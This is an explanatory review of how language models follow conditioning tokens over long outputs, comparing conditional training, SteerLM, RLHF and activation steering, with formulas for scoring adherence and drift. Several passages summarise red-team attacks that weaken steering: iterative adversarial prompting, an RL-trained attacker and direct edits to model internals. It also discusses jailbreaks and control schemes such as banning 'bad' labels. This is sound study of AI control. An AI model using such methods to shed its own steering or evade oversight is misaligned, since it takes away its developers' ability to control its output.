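# Measuring how well language models follow conditioning tokens over long generations, and comparing steering techniques

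## What is a conditioning token, and what is there to test?

A conditioning token, also called a control token, is a special symbol in a language model's input that the model has learned to treat as a condition on the text that follows. It might mean "good", "formal" or "helpfulness 4". Developers use these tokens to make one model write in different ways. A model that starts out writing formally may not still do so several thousand words later, and the same uncertainty applies to every other way of steering a model. Adherence is the degree to which the text has the requested property, and drift is a change in adherence as the text gets longer.

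### How a model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one of them, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x$ is then a product of many small predictions,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

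where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) uses the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" to show how sampling can produce a wrong answer. A well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra, but some goes to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so Melbourne will come up if the model is sampled often enough. Always taking the most probable token would avoid this, but it tends to produce repetitive text. Once the model has generated "Melbourne", it treats the word like any other input, with nothing to mark it as a mistake, and the next sentence may well be about Melbourne's parliament. Tone can drift in the same way. One curt phrase in a polite reply makes a second a little more likely, and the second makes a third more likely.

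### From labelled text to a working token

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to train a small model to avoid offensive language without removing such language from its training data. They split each document into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, an existing classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. If a sentence's toxicity score was low enough, they put a "good" token in front of it, and otherwise a "bad" token. In a forum thread, for example, the model would see a "good" token before "Thanks, that fixed it" and a "bad" token before the reply "Only an idiot would need to ask".

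Training then went ahead in the ordinary way, by next-token prediction. Insults followed "bad" much more often than "good", so a model that used the labels predicted better than one that ignored them. This is conditional training. To generate text, Korbak and colleagues gave the model a start-of-document marker and a "good" token and let it continue. In symbols, the model now computes

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

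with $c$ as the conditioning token.

"Good" here means only that Detoxify gave the sentence a low toxicity score. A conditioning token reflects whatever its labeller measured, including the labeller's errors.

The formula also shows how drift could arise. By position 5,000, $x_{<i}$ contains thousands of tokens, while $c$ is still a single token at the start. The model predicts the next token from both, and nothing in the formula keeps the influence of $c$ from shrinking.

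How much this matters depends on whether the model can repeat the label as it writes. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), explains that in the toxicity experiments the sampler blocked both the "good" and "bad" tokens during generation. The model had trained on text with a label before every sentence, but it wrote with a single label at the start, which got further away as the text grew. In a parallel experiment on Python code, the sampler blocked only "bad", so the model could write a new "good" before each line. The samples were at most 128 tokens long, and I expect little difference between the two set-ups at that length.

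### Control codes and requested returns

Conditioning tokens predate their use for marking text as "good" or "bad". Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, around what they called control codes. Labeling the text took almost no work, because text from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum already comes with a source. They put a code for that source at the start of every training sequence of 256 or 512 tokens. Some codes can be combined. "Reviews" with "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews" with "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. In both printed samples, the model then wrote the rating again, followed by a second review with the same sentiment. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that generated text can sustain a condition's effect as well as weaken it.

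CTRL also runs in reverse. Because the model gives the probability of a text under each code, Bayes' rule turns this into a ranking of codes for a given text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c).$$

In principle, that makes the model a checker of its own output, where a checker is anything that scores text for adherence. But it was sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." the top sources were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories, but without the full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations.

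The second ancestor comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on records of past play, each a sequence of situations and actions. Before each situation they inserted the return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that record:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

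At test time, the user enters the return they want. The model picks an action, the program subtracts the reward that action earned from the requested return, and the result becomes the next requested return. Chen and colleagues varied the initial request and plotted it against the return the model achieved, which is effectively an adherence test. The two were highly correlated on every task, and on some, such as the video game Pong, they matched almost perfectly. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026), which continues work on this family of models, describes the ideal as a separate policy, or way of acting, for each requested return.

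The analogy with text is limited because, as Chen and colleagues point out, text generators mostly condition on a constant class, while a return changes over time. A return-to-go token is updated at every step by subtracting the reward already received, and the current token is always close to the action it governs. A "formal" token isn't updated to reflect how formal the text has been so far, and unless someone repeats it, it gets farther from the text being generated.

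### The other ways to steer

A steering technique is any method of giving a model's output a chosen property. The most familiar is prompting, in which the user or developer describes the property in ordinary words or gives examples of it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on texts that have the property, which changes the model's weights, so the input doesn't have to mention the property.

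Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes the weights. People rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) criticizes RLHF for needing a lot of data and computing power and for altering the weights in ways that are hard to interpret. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and modifies the model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating, usually by adding a fixed vector that corresponds to the property.

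These categories overlap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) counts prompting, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the original model's predictions as ways to condition a model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of activation steering and tries to distil its effect into simpler edits. If all of these techniques impose conditions, it makes sense to test how well the condition holds under each of them.

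### porby's proposal

The forum author porby (Ross Nordby) suggested testing this in 2023, in a post called *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. The post was an entry in the AI Alignment Awards, a contest on two problems in AI safety, and was one of five out of 118 submissions to receive an honorary mention. In it, porby addressed corrigibility, which is roughly the problem of how to build a capable AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

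porby's answer was to build on models that only predict, and to get useful behaviour out of them through conditions in the input. RLHF gets useful behaviour too, but porby's complaint was that it squeezes many wishes into one reward. The post compares two models. Model A trains with the sum of a niceness score and a correctness score, so a request for a high total could bring a charming falsehood, a rude truth or anything in between. Model B receives the two scores as separate conditions, and the user can set each one.

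porby therefore proposes separate, weighted tokens. With "nice" set to 0.9 and "correct" to 0.05, the model in porby's example would cheerfully explain that dolphins have no civilization because they cannot swim. A model could produce such answers reliably only if it had learned niceness and correctness as different things. Where two properties still affected each other, porby would add a token, such as one for calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy) if an authoritative tone turned out to damage it. porby acknowledges that the scheme depends on the properties being reasonably independent. A benchmark that adds its scores together would have Model A's problem, since a gain in niceness could hide a loss in correctness.

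A conditioning token can stand for more than a single property. porby imagined a 30,000-token prompt that spells out how a model should behave. The model would generate text with that prompt in place, then be trained to produce the same text from one new token instead. The token would only identify the behavior, and the details would come from the model.

In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) later did something close to this. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They trained it to give the same predictions as the full prompt and to make the prompt's wording recoverable from the token. On role-play and school mathematics, the token kept on average 98.9% of the full prompt's score.

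That figure overstates the method's success in some cases. With the smallest model, the mathematics score was 42.0% with no prompt, 43.6% with the full prompt and 43.0% with the token, so the prompt had little effect for the token to preserve. The role-play result for Qwen3-4B is much better evidence, because the score was 38.8% without a prompt, 94.5% with it and 92.9% with the token. So the distillation porby described can work, at least for prompts of several hundred to a few thousand tokens. Dong and colleagues scored each answer as a whole, so their results don't show whether a distilled token's effect fades sooner or later than that of the prompt it replaces.

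Drift was porby's main worry about all such conditions. Without steering, porby warned, a model might slide from "a vaguely professional Q&A service to obsessive stalker". Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions, are in porby's view a faster version of the same process. As a remedy, porby suggested inserting reminders at intervals in the text, each telling the model to review everything since the last one and correct any errors or dangerous content. Training could then compress the reminder into a "self-correcting" token.

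porby's two-sentence proposal is that any method that can label text for conditional training can also check whether generated text follows the condition, and that these checks could be used to benchmark different steering techniques. The labels might come from people, another AI model, or, in areas like arithmetic, a program that verifies the answer. Korbak and colleagues had already run such checks on short samples, scoring them with the same tools that had labelled the training data. porby added the idea of using the checks to measure drift and compare techniques, but doesn't specify how long the outputs should be, how often to score them, or how to tell a real loss of adherence from a mistake by the checker.

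porby suspected that conditioning would "tend to outperform the RLHF approaches used in GPT-4", because it can absorb more and more complex forms of steering and because predictive training is more robust than reinforcement learning. The post reports no experiment that tests this prediction. In its opening note, porby says that the tests weren't finished in time for the contest and that some of the examples are weak, particularly those on steering.

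The evidence porby did cite against RLHF is that fine-tuning hurt GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice exam. That is a real problem, but it is different from drift, and a model could easily have one without the other. There is also a reason to predict the opposite, that RLHF would drift less. RLHF changes the weights, which act on the ten-thousandth token just as they act on the first, whereas a conditioning token gets further away as the text grows. porby's periodic reminders would address this if they work, but a developer could also insert reminders into the output of an RLHF-trained model.

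porby's own follow-up went in another direction. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, trained short sequences of artificial tokens to draw specific behaviours out of small models, and counted how many tokens each behaviour needed. One was enough to get most of the way to repeating a single word-piece over and over; other tasks included chess, with the players' ratings as a condition. The count measures how accessible a behaviour is to a model. It doesn't measure how long the behaviour lasts once it has started, and the paper makes no comparison with RLHF.

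## Do models trained with conditioning tokens obey them?

Models trained with conditioning tokens mostly obey them in short passages. The first good evidence comes from Korbak and colleagues' experiment with the "good" and "bad" tokens. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They used feedback from the start of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. The goals were to avoid toxic language, to avoid revealing personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide.

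### Five ways to use the same scores

Each goal had an automatic scorer. Detoxify estimated toxicity, Scrubadub counted pieces of personal information, and pycodestyle counted code-style violations. For personal information and code, a sentence or line got the "good" token only if its count was zero. The toxicity cut-off was a probability of 0.00056, so strict that some harmless sentences probably got the "bad" token.

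Conditional training was one of five ways Korbak and colleagues used these scores. Filtering removed documents with poor average scores and trained the model on the rest several times. Unlikelihood training kept the bad passages but trained the model to give their tokens lower probability. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's influence on training by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the segment's score and $\beta$ controls how strongly this favours good segments. Advantage-weighted regression gave more weight to segments that scored better than the model had predicted. For comparison, they also trained a model in the ordinary way.

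Korbak and colleagues then drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same tools. On toxicity, the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and the conditional one 0.0011, a thirteenfold drop. Conditional training also had the best score on personal information, but filtering beat it on code style. They used the distance between a model's predictions and those of a much stronger model as a rough measure of lost ability. By that measure, the filtered models lost the most on both code and personal information, while conditional training lost little. However, conditional training produced less varied samples, and filtering did better on a test of writing working programs.

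The ordinary model rarely produced offensive text, so the "good" token had little to suppress in the toxicity test. The main tests also used only the "good" token, so they don't show whether the "bad" token would have had the opposite effect.

An average is also hard to interpret as a measure of adherence. The conditional model's average of 0.0011 is about twice the cut-off for a "good" sentence, but a few very toxic samples could produce that average even if nearly all the others were below the cut-off. The share of samples that the labelling rule would call "good" would be a clearer measure. The worst samples improved too, and conditional training improved them the most, which is reassuring.

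### Labels from the start, or feedback afterwards

The usual practice is to pretrain on everything and correct the model later. To test this, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used feedback only for the rest of training. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with fine-tuning for the second half, and 0.0023 with fine-tuning for the last tenth.

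The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. On personal information, the model trained with labels throughout took all ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. For every method, scores were still rising after the tenth round, so the labels slowed the attacks but didn't stop them.

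This is good evidence for early feedback but much weaker evidence for conditioning tokens over RLHF, because the fine-tuning runs used the same five objectives, including conditional training. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. It may have been a worse method here, or it may have needed more tuning.

Feedback during pretraining can also help without conditioning tokens. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues used a stronger model to rewrite passages of pretraining text and to judge the smaller model's continuations, then trained the smaller model on those judgments with reinforcement learning. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way improved by 18.5% in safety and 36.2% in factual accuracy relative to standard pretraining. So some of the advantage Korbak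 and colleagues found may come from giving feedback early rather than from the tokens.

### Banning the "bad" token

Roger Dearnaley's 2023 forum post, *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes a much broader control scheme based on the Korbak results, but reports no experiments. Developers would label the pretraining text for many kinds of behaviour, such as deceit, anger or criminality. During generation, the sampler would block the unwanted labels, as it blocked "bad" for Korbak and colleagues, so the model could never start a passage labelled as deceitful. Dearnaley added the step of reading each label's probability before setting it to zero.

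In the two-token case, one way to compute such a warning signal at the start of each sentence would be

$$w = \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x_{<i})}{p(\text{good} \mid x_{<i}) + p(\text{bad} \mid x_{<i})}.$$

Suppose a customer insults a support bot and the probability of an "angry" label jumps from 1% to 40%. The sampler blocks the label, and the operator can flag the conversation or end it. Tracking this signal requires almost no extra computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. It could also show that a condition's influence is weakening before the text visibly changes, which would be useful for studying drift.

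Blocking a label, though, only stops the model from generating that token. The model can still write the sentence that would have followed it, so Dearnaley goes too far in arguing that a model under such a ban would never simulate a character that it recognizes as bad. Korbak and colleagues blocked the "bad" token throughout their attack tests, and the attacks still elicited steadily worse text. The signal has a similar weakness, because a model that doesn't recognize its next sentence as deceitful will assign the "deceit" label a low probability.

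Dearnaley concedes that the scheme has the usual weaknesses of classifiers, that skilled attackers would probably get around it, and that it may not cover new kinds of misbehaviour invented by a superhuman system. Dearnaley also predicts that the effect should last as long as the ban does, a claim about drift that would be easy to test.

### SteerLM and its dials

"Good" and "bad" are a switch, but porby wanted several dials that a user could set separately. SteerLM, a method from the chipmaker Nvidia, comes close to that. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, applied it to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, in four steps:

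1. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A smaller model learned to predict these ratings, along with four others, including humour and toxicity, from a public collection of conversations called Open Assistant.
2. This attribute predictor relabelled the Open Assistant conversations, so every response now had a full set of scores.
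3. The 70B model trained on those conversations with the scores in its input, and so learned what a response with correctness 4 or verbosity 1 looks like.
4. At generation, the user chose the scores. The default was 4 for everything except creativity, humour and toxicity, which were 0.

Some conditioning tokens worked better than others. Raising the verbosity setting increased the average response from 422 characters to 1,125, but raising the complexity setting increased the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades, a difference few readers would notice.

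porby's scheme also needs properties that can vary separately, and the ratings show how hard that is to arrange. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.85, so responses that were very helpful but wrong must have been rare. A model has little to learn from if a user later asks for that combination. There was a hint of the conflict that porby described, however: when Wang and colleagues trained a version without the helpfulness label, its score on a test of truthfulness rose slightly, from 0.561 to 0.575.

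### SteerLM against RLHF

Wang and colleagues also compared SteerLM with RLHF, which is the comparison needed to test porby's prediction. Their RLHF baseline used the same 70B model and a public set of human preferences. They tested the models on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 marks out of 10. SteerLM scored 7.54 and the RLHF model 7.21, though RLHF used five times as much computing power. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF on 1.4 million private comparisons, scored 6.86. Twelve volunteers then ranked the answers to the first part of each question without knowing which model had written them. They preferred SteerLM to the RLHF baseline 62.9% of the time, and to Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time.

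The two methods used different feedback, though. SteerLM used the new ratings, while the RLHF baseline used an older dataset that recorded only which of two responses people preferred. When Wang and colleagues removed the five new attributes and conditioned only on the Open Assistant ones, the score fell to 6.90. That is below the RLHF baseline and slightly below the 6.98 of a model trained on Open Assistant preferences with direct preference optimization, a simpler substitute for RLHF. It is still well above the 6.29 of a model trained on the same conversations without labels. So the labels clearly helped, but SteerLM's lead over RLHF seems to come from the richer ratings rather than from conditioning itself.

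Answer length also gives SteerLM an advantage, because it was told to write with verbosity 4. Its answers averaged 1,193 characters, compared with 832 for the RLHF model, and Wang and colleagues note that people tend to prefer longer responses. But length can't fully explain the scores, because Llama 2 Chat wrote the longest answers of the three and scored the lowest.

### Asking for the best isn't always best

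In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried quality labels on much larger models, with 7.5 and 12 billion parameters. A judge model scored each training document from 1 to 5 on qualities such as expertise, accuracy and writing style. The researchers converted the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put it at the front of the document. These labels were ordinary words rather than new special tokens, but the model learned to use them in the same way.

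Cui and colleagues measured how well their models did on tests, which shows only indirectly whether the text had the requested quality. In one run, they continued training a 7.5B model on a broad mixture of text and labelled only the mathematics and code in one part of it. They then tested the model with each label. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP), and the average over all eight tests in the study.

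| Label requested | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Ordinary training on the same mixture also averaged 46.8, so the model trained with labels did better only when given a label. This suggests that the label at generation produced the gain. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study with artificial grammars, likewise found that the benefit of training with labels depends on what the prompt provides.

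Requesting "medium-high" gave the best results on average. On GSM8K, scores rose steadily with the requested label, as expected if the model has learned what the labels mean, and requesting "low" gave worse results than using no label. On MBPP, however, "low" tied for first place. In a separate run on code alone, "medium-low" was the best label on both programming tests.

Cui and colleagues trace the result on code to the labels. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top score, and those tended to be narrow and formulaic. When they requested "high" on MBPP, the model wrote longer programs, and 11.7% of its attempts failed because of an import error, compared with 4.1% for "medium-low". These errors often came from trying to load a library that wasn't available. The model may have been following the label quite well, but the label reflected the scores of a judge whose general rubric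 wasn't designed for code.

An early version of the MBPP test shows the same problem in reverse. The tests call each function by name, and with the "high" label the model often chose a more descriptive name, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". It got the name wrong in 58% of attempts and scored 21.8%, compared with 49.6% without a label. Once Cui and colleagues put the function's first line in the prompt, the model scored 59.4% with "high" and 52.1% without a label. A benchmark that measured only task success would have recorded the first result as a serious failure of conditioning.

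When Cui and colleagues replaced the five labels with written critiques of one or two sentences, the average score rose further, from 53.1 to 55.7, although the MATH score fell. Labels helped less in supervised fine-tuning on curated answers, adding between 0.8 and 1.7 points, probably because that data varied less in quality.

### Tagging or filtering

Cui and colleagues tested deleting poor documents, a seemingly simpler alternative to labelling them, by training on only the top quality tier, the top two, or the top three of a set of mathematics documents. The more tiers they kept, the better the model did on both mathematics tests, and the gap widened as training went on. With only the top tier, performance eventually started to fall, presumably because the model was seeing the same few documents repeatedly.

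All of these training sets had labels, so the experiment shows that keeping weaker documents helps if they are labelled, but it doesn't compare labelled data with filtered, unlabelled data. Korbak and colleagues made that comparison, and their results also lean towards keeping weaker documents with labels. Filtering nearly matched conditional training on unwanted content and beat it on code style, but it reduced ability more on two of the three tasks. Filtering also means the model can't learn what to avoid, because it never sees bad text.

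### Hundreds of conditions, under attack

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of labels from two to 844 in *Steerable by Design*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activations into features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They then grouped thousands of these features into 844 units with plain-language descriptions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, on text in stretches of about 256 tokens, each with a list of some units that were present and some that were absent.

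The reasoning behind the design starts from how an ordinary model handles different kinds of text. If $f$ is the kind of text, say Wikipedia or Reddit, then

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_f p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, f)\,p(f \mid x_{<i}).$$

The model has to infer $f$ from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make it write like Reddit. Supplying $f$ directly removes the second factor, but the first still depends on the earlier text, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the condition when the two conflict. Castillo and colleagues protected the condition by giving it a separate channel that the text-generating part of the model can read but not change. The program also renews the condition for every new stretch of text.

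The test was whether a model would work a requested concept into its answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 2. Steering was stronger in Mancelle-3B than in Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size and training, whether Pythia was steered by prompting, fine-tuning for each concept, or activation steering. Prompting two stronger open models worked about as well as steering Mancelle-3B, and their answers were better overall.

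The differences were much larger when an attacker added text to the prompt to remove the concept. When an automated search chose that text, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while prompting kept 26% on one of the stronger models and 19% on the other. In a second test, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated 2 of the 37 concepts that Mancelle-3B had been expressing. But an attacker who could write directly into the model's internals removed most of the steering.

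The most useful comparison for ordinary conditioning tokens is between two copies of Pythia that Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on their steered conversations. One received the request as an instruction, and the other as a SteerLM-style list of units and levels. The instructions steered more strongly than either the list or Mancelle-3B. Under the automated search, the instructions kept 85% of their score and the list kept 73%. The trained attacker reversed that order, leaving 69% for the instructions and 82% for the list. So conditioning labels in the ordinary input had no clear advantage over instructions that the model had also been trained to follow. Mancelle-3B combines conditioning during pretraining, a separate channel, and renewal of the condition, any of which may explain its robustness.

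### How porby's prediction has fared

porby gave two reasons to expect conditioning to beat RLHF, and both now have some support. Conditions can carry complex requests, as the critiques and the 844 units show. They can also be robust, at least when a model learns them in pretraining and receives them through a channel of their own. But Castillo and colleagues compared their model with prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, not with RLHF as a way of producing the same concepts.

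HelpSteer is therefore the only one of these studies with a measured RLHF baseline, and its 70B models are from 2023. The baseline used a preference dataset from 2022 and a single training run of 800 steps. It fairly represents what an outside group could do at the time, but it is a poor proxy for GPT-4's RLHF, which porby had in mind, and a worse one for the training of current models. Given how much of SteerLM's lead disappeared without the new ratings, the result is closer to a draw than a win for conditioning.

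None of this tests porby's main worry. Korbak and colleagues stopped their samples at 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and SteerLM's answers averaged roughly 200 words. Cui and colleagues allowed 768 tokens in the detailed MBPP tests. All three groups scored each output as a whole, so a response that began well and ended badly would have received one middling score.

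## How is adherence scored, in one passage and along a long text?

Measuring drift requires scoring successive parts of a text separately. Each part is scored as a single passage, so this section starts with how to score one passage.

### Scoring one passage

The simplest score is pass or fail, which suits a condition with a sharp boundary, such as "no email addresses". For a property that comes in degrees, someone has to choose the range that counts as a pass. The system in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) writes at one of five difficulty levels, each defined as a range on a computed scale. A text passes if its value lies inside the target range. The system also records how far the value is from the middle of the range and in which direction, which distinguishes a text that is slightly too hard from one that is far too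 easy.

A graded score, such as a rating from 0 to 4, keeps that information too. But a formality rating of 3 is a success only if the user asked for 3. When a conditioning token carries a level, as SteerLM's do, the useful comparison is between the requested value $r_i$ and the delivered value $d_i$. Over $n$ requests, the mean absolute error is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - r_i|,$$

and the slope of the best-fitting line of delivered on requested values is

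$$b = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar d$ are the averages.

Suppose a user sets a formality dial to 0, 2 and 4, and the checker rates the resulting texts 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8. The absolute errors are 1.2, 0 and 1.2, which average 0.8. The slope of rating against setting is 0.4, so raising the dial makes the text more formal, but going from 0 to 4 raises the rating by only 1.6 points. The signed errors are +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so averaging them would give zero and make the dial look perfect. Testing only the middle setting would also give zero error, even for a model that ignored the dial and always wrote at 2.0.

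A model can also have a perfect slope and still have some error. If it always overshoots by half a point, the slope is 1 and the error is 0.5, and the user can correct for this by asking for half a point less. But with a slope of 0.4, a user who wants very formal text can't get it even at the highest setting.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, got much closer to the ideal with a form of activation steering. They measured how strongly a model expressed a trait at each steering strength, then used the resulting curve to choose the strength for a requested score. On new questions, requests for sycophancy of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, with a slope of 1.11 and a mean absolute error of about 3.6 points. But each average covers 100 responses, so an average near 60 could come from responses that all score about 60 or from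 a mixture of heavy flattery and none. The difference matters to a user who wants one moderately flattering answer.

Jin and colleagues made 28 requests of each model and used their measurements to identify in advance which ones the method couldn't deliver. Gemma-3-4B had the lowest average error, 4.7 points, but over only 14 requests, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 6.1 points over 22. These averages are hard to interpret without the number of requests each one covers.

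Studies of activation steering often plot behaviour against steering strength instead of a requested value. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) defines steerability as the slope of a line through those points, and a negative slope means steering had the opposite of its intended effect. The slope need not equal 1, because strength and behaviour are on different scales. The relationship may also not be linear. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), two traits grew with steering strength until the output suddenly broke down, and a third got worse at medium strengths and changed into a different behaviour at high ones.

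### Baselines and opposite conditions

A high score doesn't show that the condition did anything. Most chat models are polite anyway, so a "polite" token could score 98% without having any effect. The remedy is to run the same prompts without the condition and subtract:

$$\text{effect} = \text{score with the condition} - \text{score without it}.$$

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for each example and also counts how often steering moves the score in the wrong direction, which can happen in many examples even when the average score improves.

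Subtracting the baseline score doesn't help much if the baseline is already near the top of the scale. If the model is polite 98% of the time without a token, a "polite" token can add at most two percentage points, while a "rude" token has far more room to show an effect.

Testing the opposite condition matters even more for measuring drift. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models with prompted personas through 100-turn conversations. Sarcastic personas became less hostile over time and cold ones became warmer, as the models seemed to return to their usual manner. A test with only a warm persona could easily have missed this, because drift towards the default looks like adherence when the condition matches the default. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models are often easier to steer one way than the other, which is another reason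 to test both directions.

### Changes nobody asked for

A formal text may also come out longer or harder to read. For each property $j$ that the user didn't ask to change, the spillover is

$$s_j = \bar d_j(\text{with the condition}) - \bar d_j(\text{without it}),$$

where $\bar d_j$ is the average score for that property.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, combined error and spillover in one geometric picture. They asked models to rewrite news stories, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot synopses. Fixed formulas scored every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text became a point in a four-dimensional space. Let $u$ be the change the user asked for, as an arrow from the source text to the target, and $v$ the change the model made. The steering error is the distance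 between the target and the result, $\|u - v\|$. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|u \cdot (u - v)|}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\left\| v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\|u\|^2}\,u \right\|}{\|v\|}.$$

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot in the requested direction, divided by the size of the request. The side-effect score, called orthogonality, is the size of the change perpendicular to the requested direction, divided by the size of the whole change. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but the rewrite raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. Miscalibration is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

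That second number is close to the best any model scored with one attempt per rewrite. Over 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four properties, Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested direction as along it. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but their side effects were barely smaller. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

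Part of the problem was that models changed some properties together. When asked for more difficult text, they usually made it more formal too. Llama 3.3's steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. porby's separate tokens for niceness and correctness would have to overcome the same kind of tendency.

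Chang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. Choosing the best of four attempts from the 8B model gave a lower median error than any model's single attempt, but each further doubling of attempts helped only a little. They also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning on a simpler test with two properties. The model's mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while its side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

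The side-effect score was low before training partly because the model had returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, which avoids side effects entirely. When Chang and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, that score fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463. A model that changes nothing has a miscalibration of 1, so the trained model did worse on this measure than if it had left the text alone, and the two scores are informative only when read together.

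The side-effect score is a proportion, so if the model changed nothing else, a tiny accidental change counts the same as a huge one. It therefore helps to report the raw spillover as well. Open-ended writing also has no source text to start from, so the model's unconditioned output for the same prompt can serve as the starting point.

### Windows and the adherence curve

All of these scores can be applied to a long text one piece at a time. The tester cuts each output into windows, which are stretches of fixed length, and scores each window separately. If $a_{i,k}$ is the score of window $k$ in output $i$, and $n_k$ outputs are long enough to have a window $k$, then the adherence curve is

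$$A(k) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i a_{i,k}.$$

Scoring a text in just two windows can reveal drift. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Air-Decoding to generate 512-token texts with a requested sentiment, stating the condition as a short plain-language instruction before the text. A classifier scored the whole texts at 89.07%, the first halves at 92.47% and the second halves at 74.93%. The whole-text score is well above the average of the two halves, probably because a strong opening can lead the classifier to accept a text with a weak ending.

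The right window length depends on the property. "Yes, it is" is too short to judge for formality, and readability formulas are unreliable on a sentence or two. But a window of several thousand tokens can hide a lapse by averaging over it, as a whole-text score does. Where a text has natural units, scoring those may work better than scoring fixed lengths. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), for instance, counts how many sections of a long output meet their requirements.

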